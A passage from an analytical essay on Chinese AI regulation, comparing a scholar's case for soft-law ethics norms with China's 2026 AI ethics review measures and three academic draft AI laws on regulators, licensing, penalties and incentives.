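China has a stronger example of soft law hardening into binding rules than the Asilomar case, although Shen does not use it. In June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight soft-law principles for responsible AI, including fairness, respect for privacy and shared responsibility. In September 2021 it issued a fuller code, also soft law, with six basic requirements and more detailed norms for managing, developing, supplying and using AI.

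Higher authorities followed in March 2022, when the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy document on ethics in science and technology. They told all regions and departments to act on it, according to *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 the science ministry and other bodies published trial rules for ethics reviews across science and technology, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

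Separate rules for AI followed. China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) dates the first draft to 22 August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), ten departments adopted the final trial version on 20 March 2026 and published it on 3 April.

The 2026 measures require reviewers to examine six matters. Five closely match basic requirements in the 2021 code: human well-being, fairness, privacy, controllability and responsibility. The sixth requirement in 2021 was to improve people's understanding of ethics. The new measures move that to a section on public education and make transparency the sixth matter for review. They do not cite the 2021 code as a source, but the overlap suggests that its content has become more binding.

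The procedure has changed most, as the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) shows. Before starting work that may pose ethical risks, a project leader must submit the planned algorithms, data sources and tests, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members must attend the review meeting. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes, and can suspend it later if the risks change. Organisations without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.

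Projects that need a second review by outside experts include highly autonomous decision-making systems for use where there are health risks. Cancer software that made diagnoses without a doctor might qualify, while a tool that only marked suspicious areas for a radiologist probably would not. The measures mainly concern research and development, so they would apply more clearly to the developer than to a hospital buying a finished product. A hospital that supplied scans or helped test a prototype would have more reason to hold its own review.

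These rules are more binding than the 2021 code, but their force is still limited. The science ministry's website lists the 2023 rules as normative documents (规范性文件), which rank below agency rules and cannot create penalties. Violations of the 2026 measures are handled under other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. It is unclear what penalty a developer would face for skipping its ethics review if it broke none of those laws.

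The measures also strengthen state oversight more than public oversight. Committees must register on a national platform and file annual reports there, but the AI measures do not require them to publish individual decisions. Organisations must provide channels for reporting violations, which may help a worried employee, but a journalist would still struggle to find out why a committee had approved the cancer software.

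The measures also include several of Shen's incentives, mostly as encouragement. The government promises more certification, testing and advice, and China Electronics News says that help for smaller companies is meant to lower their compliance costs. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces and cities that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

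### What a statute could support

Shen does not explain how an AI Law should support the six mechanisms. Presumably it could do most for those that already depend on public authority. A statute could require public hospitals to buy certified software for high-risk uses, whereas the 2026 measures only encourage certification. It could also specify which companies qualify for lighter supervision and when they lose it, for example after a serious error. It could set a penalty for skipping an ethics review and protect employees who report violations. Publishing summaries of committee decisions would help the press, although a statute could not by itself create open debate.

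Engineering methods and detailed benchmarks fit better in technical standards than in a statute, but a statute could still require regulators to use the standards consistently. Zeng, Liang and Zhang give an example of inconsistent use. China's 2021 rules on car data count heart rhythm as biometric information, although the national standards on biometrics do not include it.

Using a statute this way would make some soft law less voluntary. If every public hospital had to require the same ethics certificate, a developer of cancer software could hardly do business in China without it. The certifier's norms would then work much like binding rules, and lawmakers would have to decide who may write them and how a developer can challenge a refusal to certify.

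## How Shen's position compares with the academic draft laws

Since 2023, groups of Chinese scholars have written complete drafts of an AI law. These drafts answer questions that Shen's article leaves open, such as who should regulate AI and which systems need official permission before launch.

### The three drafts

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led the earliest draft, the Model Law. A research group studying China's system of AI ethics review published version 1.0 in August 2023, two months after the State Council first listed an AI bill. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives the draft's 73 articles in English and Chinese. Version 1.1 was published on 7 September, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 was published in April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included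 in proposed AI law* (2024), its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation.

The Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), appeared in March 2024. It has 96 articles, with separate chapters on users' rights and on particular uses of AI, such as medicine and self-driving cars. Zhang Linghan teaches at China University of Political Science and Law, and Yang Jianjun at Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The other five drafters come from four other universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

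The newest draft comes from Zhejiang University, where four law and legislation institutes launched version 1.0 on 24 September 2026. It has 99 articles in eight chapters (Red Star News, 2026, *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*). Caixin lists three problems the draft is meant to address: whether AI companies may train models on illustrators' work without permission, how far a provider is liable for a language model's errors, and how victims of face-swapped videos can gather evidence and seek a remedy. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints that they must complete too many procedures before launch.

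In a Red Star News interview about the Zhejiang draft, Sun Xiaoxia traces many AI risks to a mismatch between a system's capability (能), its intelligence (智) and the task people give it (事), and does not think simple restriction is the answer. Shen is also concerned with fit, but between rules and technologies.

There is no sign that Shen took part in any of the three drafts. Shen is not among the seven named drafters of the Scholars' Draft. The published text of Model Law 1.0 credits a research group without listing its members, and the Zhejiang draft came from institutes other than Shen's own, but neither fact rules out a contribution.

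The two older drafts differ from each other on several points where Shen takes no position.

| Question | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft | Shen's 2024 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statute cover all AI? | Yes (Art. 2) | Yes, except research, personal use and free open-source AI; military AI has separate rules (Arts. 2, 95) | Doubts that uniform binding rules can fit all AI, but does not discuss a single statute |
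| Who regulates? | A National AI Office leads (Art. 12) | Existing departments, with a national coordination mechanism (Arts. 58–59) | Proposes no regulator for China |
| Who needs permission? | Developers and providers of listed products need permits; other providers file (Arts. 23–24, 44) | Only those whom another law or regulation requires to have a licence; "critical AI" carries extra duties (Arts. 49–57) | Silent on licensing and risk tiers |
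| What place do ethics norms and incentives have? | Ethics review is compulsory, and following standards can affect a fine (Arts. 40, 62) | Ethics is the first principle, and good compliance can reduce penalties (Arts. 3, 93) | Soft law should work together with hard law, supported by incentives |

### One statute for many kinds of AI

Both drafts cover the development, provision and use of AI in China, and some activities abroad that affect China. Both define AI broadly. Model Law 1.0 covers automated systems that have some autonomy and influence their surroundings through prediction, recommendation or decision-making (Art. 71). That would include both recipe recommendation apps and cancer detection software.

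A law with a broad scope can still set different duties for different systems. Zheng Zhifeng, one of the seven drafters of the Scholars' Draft, makes much the same point as Shen about the diversity of AI. In the 2024 journal symposium, Zheng observes that self-driving cars raise questions about accidents, facial recognition about data, and generative AI about copyright. Zheng still favours a single AI Law, but one that deals with typical problems in general terms and refers to other laws for the rest. Cheng Ying, another drafter, wants the law's provisions to be "broad rather than detailed" (宜粗不宜细).

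Shen uses facial recognition to show that ethical demands can conflict, describing complaints about both accuracy and surveillance. The Scholars' Draft addresses both. It would require developers to take reasonable measures against bias (Art. 32), and it would allow the processing of biometric data only for a specific purpose and where sufficiently necessary, with a preference for other methods if they would do the same job (Art. 74). But somebody would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable measure or a sufficient need in a school, a bank or a police station, and Shen would leave this kind of detail at least partly to soft law.

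The exclusions in the Scholars' Draft also narrow its reach. Han Xuzhi, another drafter, argues in the symposium that university laboratories should not have to do risk assessments for pure research, and that people who give away open-source models cannot control what others do with them. The open-source exclusion may go too far. Article 50 classes large foundation models as critical AI, but Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the law. A company could therefore release a very powerful open-source model for free and apparently owe none of the duties for critical AI. Version 2.0 of the Model Law is more cautious, since it only allows reduced liability for free, open-source AI under certain conditions.

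### One regulator or several

Under Model Law 1.0, a National AI Office would lead and other departments would cooperate. The office would write regulatory rules, organise standards for ethics and safety, handle complaints and investigate violations (Art. 51). Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who explained version 2.0 in the symposium, said a single authority would prevent several agencies from regulating the same thing. Version 2.0 also has this authority set up an expert committee on AI ethics to guide ethics reviews.

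The Scholars' Draft would instead keep the existing departments in charge of their own fields. A national mechanism would coordinate them and guide work on common rules for ethics review, risk grading and licences (Art. 58). Each department could then write more specific rules for its own industry (Art. 60). This has an advantage for medical AI, because the drug regulator already knows how to assess medical devices.

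Shen does not choose between these models. Marchant and Wallach's proposed coordinating committee is closer to the mechanism in the Scholars' Draft, but Shen does not apply the idea to Chinese ministries.

Shen's complaint about overlapping norms could support either a single office or a coordination mechanism. Cheng reports that Chinese companies find it hard to tell how official assessments of large models relate to ethics reviews, and that the two partly overlap. A single office could merge them, while a coordination mechanism could do so only if the departments agreed or someone above them insisted.

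### Licences and risk tiers

The drafts differ most on licensing. The Model Law uses a "negative list" (负面清单) of products and services that need a permit. The National AI Office would write the list and update it regularly, based on AI's economic and social importance and the harm that an attack or misuse could cause (Art. 23). A developer of a listed product would need the permit before starting research and development (Art. 24).

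To get a permit, the developer must be a Chinese legal entity headed by a Chinese citizen and have specialist staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan (Art. 25). The office normally has 45 days to decide after accepting an application, and can take ten more (Art. 27). Anyone who works without a permit risks a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue (Art. 63).

Suppose the office listed diagnostic software, so that the developer of the hospital's cancer software needed a permit. If a technical improvement or a new group of patients changed the software's risks, the developer would have to apply again (Art. 29). A second review is sensible if the change is dangerous, but developers improve AI often, and a slow office could delay safer versions as well as riskier ones. Shen does not discuss permits, but the pacing problem applies here too.

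Providers of products not on the negative list would have to file information, including a safety self-assessment, with the authorities within ten working days of launch (Art. 44). In version 1.0, this applies to the provider of the recipe app. Zhou explains that version 2.0 requires filing only from providers above a certain number of users and exempts those who only do research and development. This relieves small firms, but the number of users is a poor measure of risk. Cancer software used in three hospitals has few users but could still do serious harm, so the negative list would have to include it.

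The Scholars' Draft has no licensing system of its own, so developers and providers need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation requires one (Art. 49). Instead, it sets extra duties for critical AI, which includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size or scale of use (Art. 50). Developers and providers of critical AI must name a person responsible for safety, assess the risks every year and prepare for emergencies (Arts. 52, 54, 56).

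The cancer software would probably count as critical AI. It would still need approval as a medical device, but not a second permit from an AI office. Doctors could use its output only as a reference (Art. 72). These duties would not apply to the recipe app, but all developers and providers would have to carry out a security risk assessment before launch and keep the report for at least three years (Art. 42).

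Cheng also offers some Chinese support for Shen's thinly sourced claim that regulation can hurt small firms. Cheng cites surveys showing that small and medium-sized AI companies generally knew little about the current regulatory system, and warns that treating all companies alike could give large ones an advantage. Cheng proposes simpler filing and help with testing fees. This argument supports adjusting binding duties to a company's size, but not replacing them with voluntary guidelines.

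### Ethics norms and rewards for compliance

Model Law 1.0 would supply some of the enforcement that Shen finds lacking in ethics norms. Developers and providers would have to carry out ethics reviews under national rules (Art. 40). The authorities could order those that fail to do so to correct this, and fine those that refuse up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases the maximum fine would be RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Art. 61). The ethics review measures of 2026 have no comparable penalty of their own.

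The Scholars' Draft puts ethics first among its principles, ahead of innovation and fairness. But the principle, to "prevent and control the possible ethical risks of AI" (Art. 3), is hard to enforce because it doesn't tell developers what to do. Article 42 is more practical. It requires the compulsory risk assessment to include whether an ethics review took place. Serious violations of the law can bring a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover (Art. 82).

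Several of Shen's incentives also appear in the drafts. Both drafts give priority to safe and reliable AI in public purchasing (Model Law, Art. 22; Scholars' Draft, Art. 29) and provide for supervised trials in which companies may face lighter liability (Model Law, Art. 56; Scholars' Draft, Art. 66). The Scholars' Draft encourages industry bodies to write norms and compliance guidelines (Art. 67). It also encourages AI companies to take out insurance, and would let insurers inspect a customer's safety arrangements and charge more if the customer neglected them (Arts. 26, 44).

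The Model Law gives voluntary norms a more definite legal effect. When setting a fine, officials would have to consider whether the company had followed relevant standards or obtained certificates (Art. 62). A developer could still ignore a recommended standard without breaking the law, but might pay a larger fine for another violation. This is close to what Shen means by interaction between soft and hard law. The corresponding list of factors in the Scholars' Draft includes past compliance with the law, but not standards or certificates (Art. 83).

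Both drafts also reward internal compliance programmes. Under the Model Law, a company that breaks the rules can avoid administrative punishment entirely if its programme passes an evaluation (Art. 69). The Scholars' Draft allows reduced penalties or none, but the company must also cooperate, correct its mistakes and accept punishment (Art. 93). The second rule is safer, because a company should not be able to avoid punishment just by having a well-designed compliance department. It still gives companies a reason to keep such a department, which a published list of principles does not.

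The drafts give less support to Shen's pressure mechanism. The Model Law would require developers of foundation models to publish an annual social responsibility report and accept supervision by a body made up mainly of outsiders (Art. 43). Both drafts let people report violations to the authorities, but neither protects employees who report their own company.

### Whether to legislate now

The drafts show what a law could contain, but many Chinese scholars and officials disagree about when to pass one. In 2025, Zhou Guangquan, of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, saw no urgency for a comprehensive law, and Mei Xiaying, a legal scholar, argued that it was too early for one. Shi Jianzhong, another legal scholar, urged legislation that December.

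One reason for acting soon is the low rank of the existing rules. Zhou Hui says this limits what they cover and the tools they can use. The lawyer Zeng Lin gives an example in Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). The 2023 measures on generative AI forbid providers from infringing intellectual property when they train models. A court can use those measures to judge how careful a provider should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding whether it infringed copyright.

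A statute could settle whether developers may train AI on copyrighted data. Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft would let them do so without permission or payment if they used the data for a different purpose, did not unreasonably harm the owner and clearly marked the source. The same could be done without an AI Law, and Zeng would rely on a revised Copyright Law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases. The example is therefore strong evidence for higher-ranking rules on training data, but weaker evidence for a comprehensive statute.

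Those who favor waiting argue that lawmakers know too little. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng names three things they need to understand before passing a comprehensive law: how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules work in practice. Lawmakers can learn some of this from court cases and local experiments. But Zhi does not say how much knowledge would be enough, and AI is changing so quickly that a cautious legislature could always find a reason to wait another year.

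Waiting also has a drawback, which several experts described to Procuratorial Daily as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course fairly easily but cannot foresee the harm. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has spread and is hard to change. The newspaper reports an early consensus among scholars that China should neither attempt one all-embracing law in a single step nor leave the technology alone. Scholars who share this view can still disagree considerably about the order and size of the steps.

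Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, defends the present approach of fast, targeted rules as steps towards a fuller law. Zhang argues that regulators have acted when particular uses of AI began to cause social concern, instead of regulating AI in the abstract. This position is compatible with the Scholars' Draft, of which Zhang is a lead author. In the 2024 symposium, Zhang had already called for a system that regulators could revise as AI changed, with risk tiers that they would keep up to date (Art. 61 of the draft). The legislature may be taking a similar approach. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that Wang Hongyu, of its Legislative Affairs Commission, has set out new priorities without abandoning earlier policy.

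Dai Xin, Shen's colleague at Peking University, says more about the form the law should take than about when it should be passed. Dai attributes the efficiency of China's AI regulation to tools the country first developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. Dai wants the new law to provide a framework of values and procedures, set a minimum level of safety, and leave companies some room to make mistakes.

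### Where Shen's argument fits

Shen has not taken a side on the AI Law, so any comparison with these camps is an inference. Shen shares the cautious camp's concern that a law written too broadly or too early will fit badly. But Zhi and Zhang mostly defend narrower binding rules, while Shen mainly argues for soft law. Shen's objection would also apply to an agency rule that imposed one detailed duty on every AI developer, even though ministries could change such a rule faster than a statute.

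Supporters of legislation can also cite Shen, since a statute could supply some of the enforcement, coordination and incentives that ethics norms lack. Shen does not suggest in the article that soft law must come first or that a statute must wait until the technology settles.

A framework statute that left details to agency rules and soft law would therefore address much of Shen's concern. Dai's proposal fits that description best. The Scholars' Draft comes fairly close, although its 96 articles include some detailed duties that apply to every provider. A licensing scheme that treated all AI alike would address much less of his concern, because AI systems carry very different risks.

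The Model Law is less extreme, since most products would need only filing and version 2.0 exempts many of those. How well it fits Shen's argument depends mainly on how long its negative list is, which the draft lets the National AI Office decide. A short list of dangerous uses would leave plenty of room for soft law, while a long one would require much of the industry to get the office's permission.

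A framework law carries a similar risk. Under the Scholars' Draft, every department could write AI rules for its own field, and industry bodies would add guidelines. Without firm coordination, the developer of the cancer software could face different requirements from the drug regulator, the industry ministry and its trade association. This would be much like the confusion Shen criticizes in today's ethics norms.
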